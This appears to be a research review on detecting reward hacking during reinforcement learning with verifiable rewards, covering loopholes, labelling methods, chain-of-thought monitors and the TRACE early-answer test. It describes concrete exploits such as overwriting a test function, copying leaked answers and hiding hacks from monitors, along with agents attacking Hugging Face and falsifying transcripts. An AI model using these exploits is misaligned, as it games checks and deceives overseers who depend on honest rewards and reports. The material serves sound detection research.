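# Detecting Reward Hacking from Gradients and Activations during Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

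## Reward hacking under verifiable rewards, and the signals inside a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For a coding task, it runs the model's code against tests. Answers that pass earn a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rewarded answers more frequent. Nobody grades the reasoning, which keeps the method cheap but also means that a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

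A model that hacks its reward may still write reasoning that looks like an ordinary solution, so reading its text does not always reveal the hacking. Some researchers therefore use the model's activations, which are the intermediate results it computes while processing text, and its gradients, which describe how its weights would change if it were trained on a given response.

Detecting reward hacking matters because the harm can extend beyond a spoiled training run. Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), that models which hack rewards can also start to behave badly outside the tasks they cheated on. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running on a benchmark of hacking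 exercises (an evaluation, not a training run) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wong and colleagues say the agents were trying to fetch the benchmark's answer key. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents already knew how to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had reached by cheating. METR's account of the motive probably deserves more weight because it had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, although it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls often unreliable.

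### From a prompt to a weight update

In each training step, the model being trained, usually called the policy, samples several responses to a prompt. These responses are known as rollouts. A verifier, the program or rule that checks answers, gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then determines how strongly each rollout should change the weights, and in which direction.

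A common choice of algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method that GRPO modifies trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that second model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. With G rollouts and rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
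```

where std is the standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage, whatever that token contributed to the answer. GRPO also has two safeguards, a limit on how far one update can shift the policy and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Leaving those aside, and ignoring a correction for length, the update is

```
change in weights ∝ average over i of A_i × ∇θ log πθ(y_i | x)
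```

Here πθ(y_i | x) is the probability that a policy with weights θ gives response y_i to prompt x. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(y_i | x) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The advantage is a number that scales the gradient, reversing its direction when negative.

Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, rollout 1 solves the problem, rollout 2 hacks by copying an answer that the prompt accidentally gave away, and rollouts 3 and 4 end in wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Rollouts 1 and 2 each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and rollouts 3 and 4 each get −1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would give ±0.87. Under either convention, the hack and the solution get the same advantage.

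The hack can get an even larger advantage on a harder prompt. Suppose no rollout solves the problem and only the hack passes. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the hack's advantage is about +1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation raises advantages on questions where nearly every rollout fails or nearly every rollout passes. The intended benefit is that a rare correct answer to a hard question gets a large advantage, but a rare hack gets the same advantage.

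### Proxy reward, true reward and loopholes

The proxy reward is the reward the verifier assigns. The true reward reflects what the designers intended to reward, and they usually cannot measure it during training. A loophole is a flaw in the task, prompt or verifier that lets a response receive the proxy reward without solving the task.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute. The model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It can rewrite both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True" without an error. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Khalifa and colleagues count a response as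 reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The model can hack the reward by changing the target to something it can reach, or by replacing the test with one that always passes.

Applied to the group of four above, the two rewards give different updates:

| Rollout | Proxy reward | Advantage from proxy reward | True reward | Advantage if the true reward were available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
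| 1: solves the problem | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2: copies the leaked answer | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3: wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4: wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The final answer in rollout 2 is correct, so the rollout earns no true reward only if that reward also depends on how the model reached the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this wider definition, which seems hard to avoid when answers are leaked.

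According to *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), loopholes can exist in the verifier, the prompt or the set of possible answers.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of reward hacking with a flawed verifier. In its tasks, a model sees trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must write a logical rule that separates the two, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the output gives each listed train the right label, so it accepted answers from some models that listed the labels train by train instead of stating a rule. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one base model. The first was trained with this lax verifier, and a gap between its proxy performance and its real performance opened midway through training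 and kept widening. The second was trained with a verifier that renamed the trains, so that a list of labels would fail but a genuine rule would still work, and its gap stayed near zero. This is better evidence that the flaw causes the hacking than the paper's other comparison, in which the GPT-5 family used the shortcut and GPT-4o did not, because those models differ in many ways besides their training rewards.

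The second kind of loophole is an answer leaked in the prompt. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as a problem ID and placed it before the question. A model that notices the pattern can copy the number.

A small answer space creates a loophole even if nobody plants one. Wang, Pham and colleagues studied this on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn reward by guessing or by always picking the option that was most common in training. With five options, a random guess is correct one time in five, and training then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before it. Calling this reward hacking stretches the term a little, because a lucky guess need not exploit anything, but it fits the definition of proxy reward without true reward.

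Researchers built most of these loopholes deliberately, but loopholes also arise by accident. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model in the verifier, which then passed answers it should have failed. Adding a style check fixed the problem.

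### Explicit and implicit hacking

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. In explicit hacking, the model writes the exploit in its chain of thought, for example that it will overwrite the test or that the problem ID seems to be the answer. In implicit hacking, the chain of thought looks like an ordinary solution, with no mention of the loophole.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues give an example from their leaked-answer environment. The problem is to count the ways to arrange seven books under certain constraints, and the correct answer is 48. The model reasons about pairs and gaps in the usual textbook manner, arrives at 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, and gives the product as 48. The product is actually 96, so the final answer is correct even though the reasoning is wrong. In a second environment, where the verifier accepts any negative number, a model does an ordinary calculation, gets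 115,200, and puts a minus sign in front of its final answer.

A careful reader could catch both of these, so "implicit" is partly a matter of how closely someone looks. The word also implies nothing about intent. It describes the text, and leaves open whether the model represents what it is doing as cheating. What the examples do establish is that a written derivation can be a poor record of where an answer came from, which limits any detector that reads only the reasoning. (The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, often discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning. But METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.)

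### Why the training reward does not reveal the problem

The obvious thing to watch during training is the share of rollouts that pass. It cannot separate hacks from solutions, because both add to it equally. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put this formally. Let p_G be the probability that the policy gives a correct response and p_H the probability that it gives a hack. The quantity that RLVR maximises is

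```
J = p_G + p_H
```

and nothing in it depends on the split between the two terms. If p_G falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while p_H rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward climbs from 0.6 to 0.9, and the training curve looks like success.

Moya and colleagues also study when the hacked share of passing responses grows. In their idealised model of training, with small continuous steps and a fixed verifier, two terms determine this growth. One, which they call hack bias, is larger when the share is already larger, so hacking can reinforce itself. The other can raise or lower the share, so runaway growth is not inevitable.

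Experiments with a measurable true reward show the same pattern. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain an access-control policy's decisions by naming the features that caused each one. One of their verifiers checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalise unnecessary ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and one late response cited eight features where three would have been enough. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact verifier, the true reward rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs from the same starting point. The lax verifier's harm appeared in all ten replication runs, but its size varied and was within the noise in three of them.

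The gap was much larger in the leaked-answer mathematics environment of Wang and colleagues (2026). A model trained there without any countermeasure scored 67.9% on test prompts that contained the leak, but 5.7% on a test that also swapped in wrong hints. A model trained on clean prompts scored 48.4% on that second test. A held-out test set would have revealed the problem only if it lacked the leak, and a developer who knew to remove the leak would presumably have removed it from the training data too.

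However, models do not always learn to exploit a loophole. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly in their environment, only two learned to exploit it. They then fine-tuned models that had not learned to hack on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After reinforcement learning, two of these models hacked more than 96% of the time. A developer could not have told from the reward curve whether a model was hacking.

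A perfect reward is no more informative. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a verifier that checked only the decision, not the reasons for it. Almost every rollout passed from the start, so in 137 of 150 steps the rewards within each group were identical, every advantage was zero, and the model received no learning signal. The proxy reward stayed at 1.000 throughout those steps, while the true reward drifted to 0.714.

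Moya and colleagues prove that no record of a training run, however complete, is enough on its own to reveal reward hacking, a limit that also applies to detectors that look inside the model. The argument compares two worlds with the same verifier. In the first, every response that passes is correct, while in the second, some passing responses are hacks. The verifier issues the same rewards in both worlds, so training unfolds in the same way, and the full record of the run, including the policy's weights, its gradients and anything derived from them, has the same distribution. Any alarm that uses this record alone must therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

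This rules out a detector that needs no outside information about correctness. Useful detectors are still possible, because the theorem allows any assignment of correctness consistent with the verifier's rewards, including very strange ones, and in practice people know a good deal about what a solution looks like. A person who marks a few responses as hacks after inspecting them adds information that the training record lacks. A researcher who assumes that hacking takes less effort than solving does too. How well a detector works then depends on how much can be inferred from that small amount of outside information.

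### Activations and gradients

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for that token, called an activation, often with thousands of entries. A 500-token response in a 36-layer model yields 18,000 activations, so anyone who builds a detector on them has to choose which layers and tokens to read, or how to average over them.

The second signal starts from the probability of the whole response. A model assigns each token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the log-probability of the response is the sum

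```
log πθ(y | x) = Σ_t log πθ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))
```

The gradient of a response's log-probability has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. A model with three billion weights gives three billion numbers for every response, so a practical detector has to restrict and compress them.

Activations show what the model computed as it processed the response, while the gradient shows how its weights would have to change to make that response more likely.

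The gradient is also the quantity in the GRPO update that the advantage multiplies. In the group of four, the solution and the hack have the same advantage, +1, but they generally have different gradients, and so they push the weights in different directions. There is a reason to expect the difference to be systematic. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the rate at which training shifts the balance between hacks and correct responses is

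```
d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = (s_H − s_G) · g
```

where s_H and s_G are the average log-probability gradients of hacks and of correct responses, and g is the gradient of the reward J. If the two averages were equal, the right-hand side would be zero and training would leave the balance alone. So wherever training in this idealised setting does tilt the policy towards hacking, the two averages must differ.

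That claim is about averages, but a detector has to judge single responses. A response's gradient also reflects its topic, length and wording, which can easily obscure the hack's effect. Activations have the same weakness. Wang, Pham and colleagues hypothesize that hacks and solutions differ enough for a detector to separate them, which has to be tested empirically.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose 100 responses pass the verifier and 20 of them are hacks. A detector flags 25 responses, of which 15 are hacks and 10 are honest solutions.

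- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hacks: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of hacks that the detector flags: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It is high only when both are high.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest solutions that the detector flags by mistake: 10/80 = 0.125.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that output a score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest solution. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

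F1 depends heavily on how common hacking is. A detector that flags every response gets an F1 of 0.33 when 20% of responses are hacks, and 0.95 when 90% are. Since the share of hacks changes during training, F1 scores from different checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different steps) are not directly comparable. AUC is unaffected by the share of hacks, but using the detector still requires choosing a threshold for flagging a response.

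A low false-positive rate can also mislead when hacks are rare. Wong and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 5%. Early in a run, there might be only 10 hacks among 1,000 responses. A detector with that rate would flag about 50 honest solutions, so even if it caught all 10 hacks, its precision would be about 17%.

Wang and colleagues (2025) use "AUC" for the area under a different curve, which plots the reward a model can already obtain against how much of its reasoning it has written. This area scores a single response and does not by itself measure the detector's accuracy. The accuracy measures all require each response to be labeled as a hack or not, and researchers need a separate procedure to produce those labels.

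## How a response is labelled as hacking

Researchers use three main methods to label responses as hacks or honest solutions. They change a leaked answer and see whether the model still gets the problem right, run the same response through both a flawed check and a sound one, or have a language model judge the response. These methods do not label the same set of responses as hacks, so two detectors with equal F1 scores may be detecting different things.

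### Changing the leaked answer

Wang, Joshi and colleagues built two leaked-answer settings, and Wang, Pham and colleagues reused both. The first disguises the answer as a problem ID. It uses mathematics problems from Big-Math, with 24,379 for training and 1,498 for both validation and testing detectors. The second uses programming problems with test cases from APPS. A whole program is hard to disguise as an ID, so the prompt openly includes a correct solution, with instructions that the model should not use it and should say that it is cheating if it does.

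Both teams label responses with a counterfactual test. They take a response that passed when the prompt contained the correct answer, replace that answer in the prompt with a wrong one, and run the model again. The original response counts as honest if the model still gets the problem right, and as a hack if it now fails.

In one APPS problem, the model must write a function that takes a number and returns the next bigger number with the same digits, so that 2017 gives 2071. With the correct solution in the prompt, a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) lists some sensible steps and then gives code for the task. With a wrong solution in the prompt, it again lists steps about rearranging digits, but its code does something unrelated: it checks whether each digit of a number equals the number of times that digit's position appears as a digit in the number. The code evidently came from the prompt rather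 than the reasoning, so the first response is a hack.

The label is convincing here because the model reproduced something it is unlikely to have written on its own. But the rule only requires a wrong answer, and models also give wrong answers for other reasons. The table below shows four ways a model might respond to the leak.

| How the model treats the leak | Correct answer leaked | Wrong answer leaked | Nothing leaked | Label |
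|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and solves the problem | right | right | right | honest |
| Copies it | right | wrong | wrong | hack |
| Solves the problem, but gives way if the leak disagrees | right | wrong | right | hack |
| Copies it if it looks plausible, otherwise solves the problem | right | right | right | honest |

The third row describes a model that can solve the problem but answers incorrectly when given a false hint. When the leaked answer is correct, it agrees with the model's own work, so the rewarded response may be an ordinary solution. The test still labels it a hack. This label is defensible as a description of the model's tendencies, since a model that abandons a valid derivation for an unexplained number is relying on the leak. But a detector has to judge a single response, which may show no trace of those tendencies. If the test removed the leak instead of falsifying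 it, the model would still solve the problem and its response would not be labelled a hack. Wang, Joshi and colleagues chose the false hint because it is the stricter test.

The fourth row shows the opposite error. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model could quickly check the leaked answer and copy it only if it passes. The test would then label the copied response as honest.

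The test also relies on a second response, which adds noise. Suppose a model ignores the leak and solves a problem 70% of the time. If the researchers sample one new response, 30% of the model's honest solutions to that problem will be labelled as hacking. This matters most early in training, before hacks dominate. Wang, Pham and colleagues count 109 hacks in a set of 370 Big-Math responses from training step 5, or 29%. Unreliable solving could account for a good part of that share, but not of the 92% they report at step 20.

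### Running one response through two checks

Researchers can remove the noise by keeping the response fixed and changing only the verifier. In the setting where the verifier accepts any negative number, Wang, Joshi and colleagues check the same answer again with a verifier that lacks this exception.

Wong and colleagues get especially clean labels in this way from a coding environment. They train Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one, and the model is graded by its own tests. A function that returns immediately without testing anything is enough. Wong and colleagues sort the responses into five categories:

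| Category | Overwrites `run_tests` | Passes its own tests | Passes the real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | – | yes |
| Incorrect | no | – | no |
| Reward hacking | yes | yes | no |
| Attempted reward hacking | yes | no | not specified |
| Correct; attempted reward hacking | yes | yes | yes |

These labels are nearly certain because running the code establishes everything in the table, with no need to interpret the model's reasoning or sample a second response. The remaining uncertainty comes from the real tests, which might pass a program with a rare bug or fail a correct one that runs too slowly.

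Running the code shows what it did, but not why the model wrote it. Some of the hacks that Wong and colleagues observed are blatant, such as printing the test values instead of checking them. Others check only the simple examples in the problem statement, which a programmer might do in good faith after reading the prompt as a request for tests. Responses in the last category of the table solve the problem but also overwrite the tests. They deserve the reward, but a detector may flag them as hacks. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on how the researchers reduce the five categories to two.

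The method also requires the two checks to differ only in the loophole. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a case where they differed in other ways. EleutherAI built a test environment called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own exploitable verifier, and the difference between its reward and that of a single secure verifier is meant to measure hacking. But some exploitable verifiers also had too few tests, so they passed honest programs with bugs that the secure verifier caught. Many of the "hacks" in one training run were of this sort, though EleutherAI reports fewer of them in later versions of the dataset. Wong and colleagues avoid the problem because they label a response as hacking only if the model overwrote the test function, so an honest program with a bug is labelled incorrect.

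Helff and colleagues turn the double check into a general procedure, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, for tasks where the model must find a rule. This is the method behind the train-renaming verifier described earlier. A model might give either of these two answers to a task in which train0 is eastbound and has a red car:

```
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

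The first line just states the label of one train. The second is a rule, which reads "train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red". The procedure then renames every object but leaves attributes such as "red" alone. Once train0 has become t1, say, the first line fails and the rule still works. With H for the model's answer, T for the task and T′ for the renamed task, the definition is

```
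H is a shortcut if H passes on T and fails on T′
```

The procedure needs only the model's output, so Helff and colleagues could apply it to commercial models whose weights and reasoning they could not see. It also detects answers that are lists phrased as rules, for example that a train is eastbound if it has one of eleven named cars.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks and found about 500 shortcuts, all in models they classify as trained with RLVR. For the OpenAI models, they only presume this training. The shortcuts were very unevenly spread. GPT-5 Nano produced 368, GPT-5 Mini produced 83 at high reasoning effort, 32 at medium and none at low, and GPT-5 produced 4. Of three OLMo models with documented RLVR training, one produced 13 and the other two none. They call the behaviour systematic in RLVR-trained models, but that description fits GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini much better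 than the rest.

The choice of check greatly affects scores where shortcuts are common. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 Nano found a real rule in about 3% of cases and took a shortcut in 184 of 250 (74%). The lax check would count both, giving it a score of about 77%, well above GPT-5's 50%.

Renaming does not catch every response that merely lists the eastbound trains. Attributes stay fixed, so a model could describe each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and loads and join the descriptions with "or". That list would still work after the renaming. The procedure also needs a task with parts that can change without affecting the correct answer, such as the object names in a logic puzzle, and many tasks have no such parts.

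### Asking a language model to judge

AR-LSAT, the set of multiple-choice logic questions, has no leaked answer to falsify and no second verifier. Wang, Pham and colleagues therefore have GPT-5 read each problem and response and decide whether the reasoning is "reasonable". To qualify, a response must meet all eight conditions in GPT-5's instructions, which include applying each rule correctly, covering all necessary cases and making no unexplained jumps. The instructions do not mention hacking. A response counts as a hack if its answer is correct but GPT-5 judges its reasoning unreasonable.

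This definition includes lucky guesses, but a rough calculation suggests that it also includes many other responses. The trained models get about 45% of the test questions right. Suppose a model like this picks one of the five options at random whenever it has no sound argument. To reach 45%, it would need a sound argument for about 31% of the questions and would guess another 14% correctly, so guesses would make up about 30% of its correct answers. Yet GPT-5 labelled 226 of the 258 responses counted at training step 5 as hacks, or 88%, and 78% at step 30. (Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the uneven group sizes at step 5 to how they built the dataset.) Most of these responses are probably neither guesses nor exploits. A model that correctly rules out four options but skips one case would also fail GPT-5's conditions. A share this high after five steps seems to reflect how a small model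 reasons, rather than a trick it learned in training.

The AR-LSAT label records whether the written reasoning supports the answer, while the counterfactual label records whether the answer depends on the leak. If a model copies a leaked answer and then invents a flawless proof, the counterfactual test labels the response as hacking but the AR-LSAT judge does not. A response that makes a slip, recovers, and reaches the same answer whatever the prompt leaks would get the opposite labels. Someone filtering training data might be happy to discard both responses, since sound reasoning didn't produce the reward in either case. But doing well on AR-LSAT shows only that a detector can recognise unsound reasoning, not that it can recognise hacking. Altering the question slightly and checking whether the model still gets it right would be closer to the counterfactual test. Wang, Joshi and colleagues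 cite earlier work in which models trained on such closed-ended questions did poorly after changes of this kind, and they suspect that the models had learned to guess.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared one, GPT-5.3, with the counterfactual test on the APPS problems. They had sorted the responses into two groups, and GPT-5.3 read 16 examples from each. In the group with fewer hacks, it labelled 94% to 100% of the examples genuine, depending on the checkpoint, while the counterfactual test cleared only 55% to 59%. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.3 read the most typical members of the group and had different instructions from the AR-LSAT judge. On Big-Math, the two methods agreed much more closely at first. Still, a judge that reads only the response is unlikely to spot copied code that comes with a plausible explanation.

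*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) evaluates judges more favourably. It let coding agents hack by hardcoding test cases or editing the test files, and compared a language-model judge, held-out tests and a check for edited test files with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. This is consistent with the less favourable result if judges are good at detecting hacks that are visible in the code but poor at detecting others.

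Wong and colleagues use judges in two further environments. In the medical-chat environment, the model answers patients' questions, and each training prompt ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong in half the cases. A large Qwen3 model acts as the judge and compares each answer with a physician's. Agreeing with the physician earns 1.0, and agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion, which is the hack, earns 0.5. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 96% of 50 comparisons. But the same judge also issues the reward, so if the model finds a phrasing that leads the judge to wrongly accept an answer, that answer gets both the reward and the label "correct". When the patient's suggestion is right, the label does not distinguish answers based on medical knowledge from answers that only agree with the patient.

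In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for detail, accuracy and quality. Detail counts double, so the model can increase its reward by inventing facts. One language model extracts the factual claims, and another checks them against an excerpt from the beginning of the person's Wikipedia article. A biography counts as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70, which takes at least 11 claims, and the excerpt supports fewer than 20% of them. Wong and colleagues chose these cut-offs by looking at typical scores. Human reviewers agreed with 88.5% of the fact-checker's verdicts, but the fact-checker also rejects true claims that the excerpt does not mention. Even before training, the excerpts supported only 23% of claims on average, so whether a biography counts as a hack probably depends largely on how many claims it makes.

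### Planted loopholes and emergent hacks

Researchers planted a loophole in nearly all of these test sets. The sets differ more in how the model comes to use it. In the leaked-answer settings, the exploit is a single step, and training reinforces it until almost every response is a hack. This produces many labelled examples, but they are all alike, and a detector can score well on them without recognising hacking. In one experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues took the hacks from a model trained with the loophole and the honest responses from a model trained without it, so a detector could score well by telling the two models apart. Some activation studies go further and label each response only by which adapter (a small set of added weights) produced it. In another experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues used one model but added its responses to leak-free prompts to the honest group, so a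 detector could score well by picking up differences between the prompts.

Wong and colleagues call the hacks in their environments emergent because they neither tell the model to hack nor show it examples. On their standard set of coding problems, every run without a countermeasure ended in hacking. The hacks vary, and the model learns them through ordinary training, so these environments are a better test of whether a detector can handle hacks nobody scripted. The loophole itself is not emergent, however, because Wong and colleagues added the sentence that names the test function.

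EleutherAI had much less success with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried many variations of training in djinn, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI rejected such prompts as too unlike normal training. It then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked to hack, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5%.

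Wong and colleagues also used a Qwen3 model, and a smaller one, but theirs learned to hack, most likely because it met the same loophole in every problem and had to discover it only once. Djinn spreads its problems over 26 kinds of loophole. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models are bad at carrying a tendency to hack from one problem to another, which would make hacking harder to learn in djinn but hardly matter with a single loophole. Difficulty may also contribute, since only 60% of the runs ended in hacking when Wong and colleagues switched to easier problems. A failure to hack in one environment is therefore weak evidence of what the same family of models will do in another.

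Researchers can also have a model write hacks on request instead of collecting them from a training run. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents a dataset of coding hacks generated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and verified by people. A dataset like this can cover many more kinds of hack than one training run produces, and it suits detectors that read text. It is less suitable for detectors that use activations or gradients. Researchers can run the text through another model and record these, but the recordings show how that model processes a hack it did not produce.

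None of these sets covers a loophole the researchers did not know about. The exact labels all depend on knowing the flaw, because someone has to falsify the leak, restore the real tests or rename the trains. For an unforeseen loophole, the only labels available at first come from people or language models reading the responses, and they tend to miss implicit hacks.

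## Detectors that use only text and behaviour

The simplest way to detect reward hacking is to have a second language model read what the policy wrote. Another way is to interrupt the policy partway through its reasoning and check whether it can already earn the reward. Neither method uses activations or gradients, so a detector that uses them is worth building only if it is more accurate or takes less compute.

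### Chain-of-thought monitors

A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that receives the task, the policy's reasoning and answer, and instructions on what to look for. Wang, Joshi and colleagues gave their monitor six questions, such as whether the reasoning proceeds step by step, whether the answer looks like a guess, and whether the response relies on information not in the question. The monitor writes a short analysis and then a verdict of "genuine", "hacking" or "unclear". Other monitors return a suspicion score, which lets researchers choose a threshold and compute an AUC.

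*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method of using a monitor to read a model's reasoning. According to Wang, Joshi and colleagues, this monitor did better than monitors given only outcomes. But when training put strong pressure on models to satisfy the monitor, they learned to hack without revealing it in their reasoning.

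A monitor is more likely to catch a hack when the policy has to write more of it down. In one experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues leaked the answer as an expression the policy had to work out, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. A monitor with 72 billion parameters could catch hacks that took several steps of arithmetic, because the policy did the arithmetic in its reasoning. It failed when the policy only had to copy a number. It also failed on the negative-number loophole, because adding a minus sign takes no reasoning. Larger monitors did better overall, although going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little. Hacks by stronger policies were harder to catch because those policies wrote their reasoning better.

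Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy in *RH-Detect*. They converted eleven public datasets to a common format and tested six inexpensive language models, with no extra training, on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUC of 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean responses. The choice of model matters a lot, since GPT-5 Nano reached only 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35%.

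These scores are probably high because many of the hacks in the datasets, unlike a copied answer, are visible in the response itself. One example is code that replaces a test with one that always passes, and four of the models classified examples of this type correctly at least 98% of the time. Accuracy was lower on two datasets of long transcripts in which agents use tools, by 11 to 16 percentage points for the four strongest models that Quan and colleagues could test on every dataset. These two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and labelling, so length may not be the cause.

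Training a monitor on labelled hacks does not reliably help. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Fine-tuning raised the AUC on five of the held-out datasets but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other, a collection of short tasks whose prompts describe an exploitable scoring rule. Any detector trained on labelled examples, whatever its inputs, could fail in the same way when the hacks change.

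### TRACE: forcing an early answer

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which Wang, Joshi and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests whether the model needed its reasoning in the first place. It works as follows:

1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its reasoning at several points, for example after the first quarter.
2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately. The prompt stays the same, including any leaked answer.
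3. Record the average proxy reward at each cut. For mathematics, this is the share of five sampled answers that pass. For code, it is the share of tests that one sampled program passes, or 1 if the program exploits a loophole in the verifier.
4. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its score is above a threshold, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues set to the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

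The two curves below are invented to show the calculation.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hacking response | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Invented solving response | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

With cuts a quarter apart, and straight lines between the points, the area is

```
0.25 × (r_0/2 + r_25 + r_50 + r_75 + r_100/2)
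```

where r_25, for instance, is the reward with 25% of the reasoning kept. The hacking response gets 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.90, and the solving response gets 0.25 × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.275. If the model averaged 0.40 before training, TRACE would flag only the first. Both responses end with a correct answer, and both might contain equally convincing reasoning.

In one real case, the model had to count the irregular triangles whose corners are corners of a cube, and the answer, 24, had leaked into the prompt. The model's reasoning reached a different number, appeared to correct itself, and ended at 24. When forced to answer early, the model could already give 24, so the answer did not come from the apparent correction.

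Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with chain-of-thought monitors on mathematics and programming problems. On responses from one 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also worked on the negative-number loophole, because the model gave negative answers even when forced to answer early.

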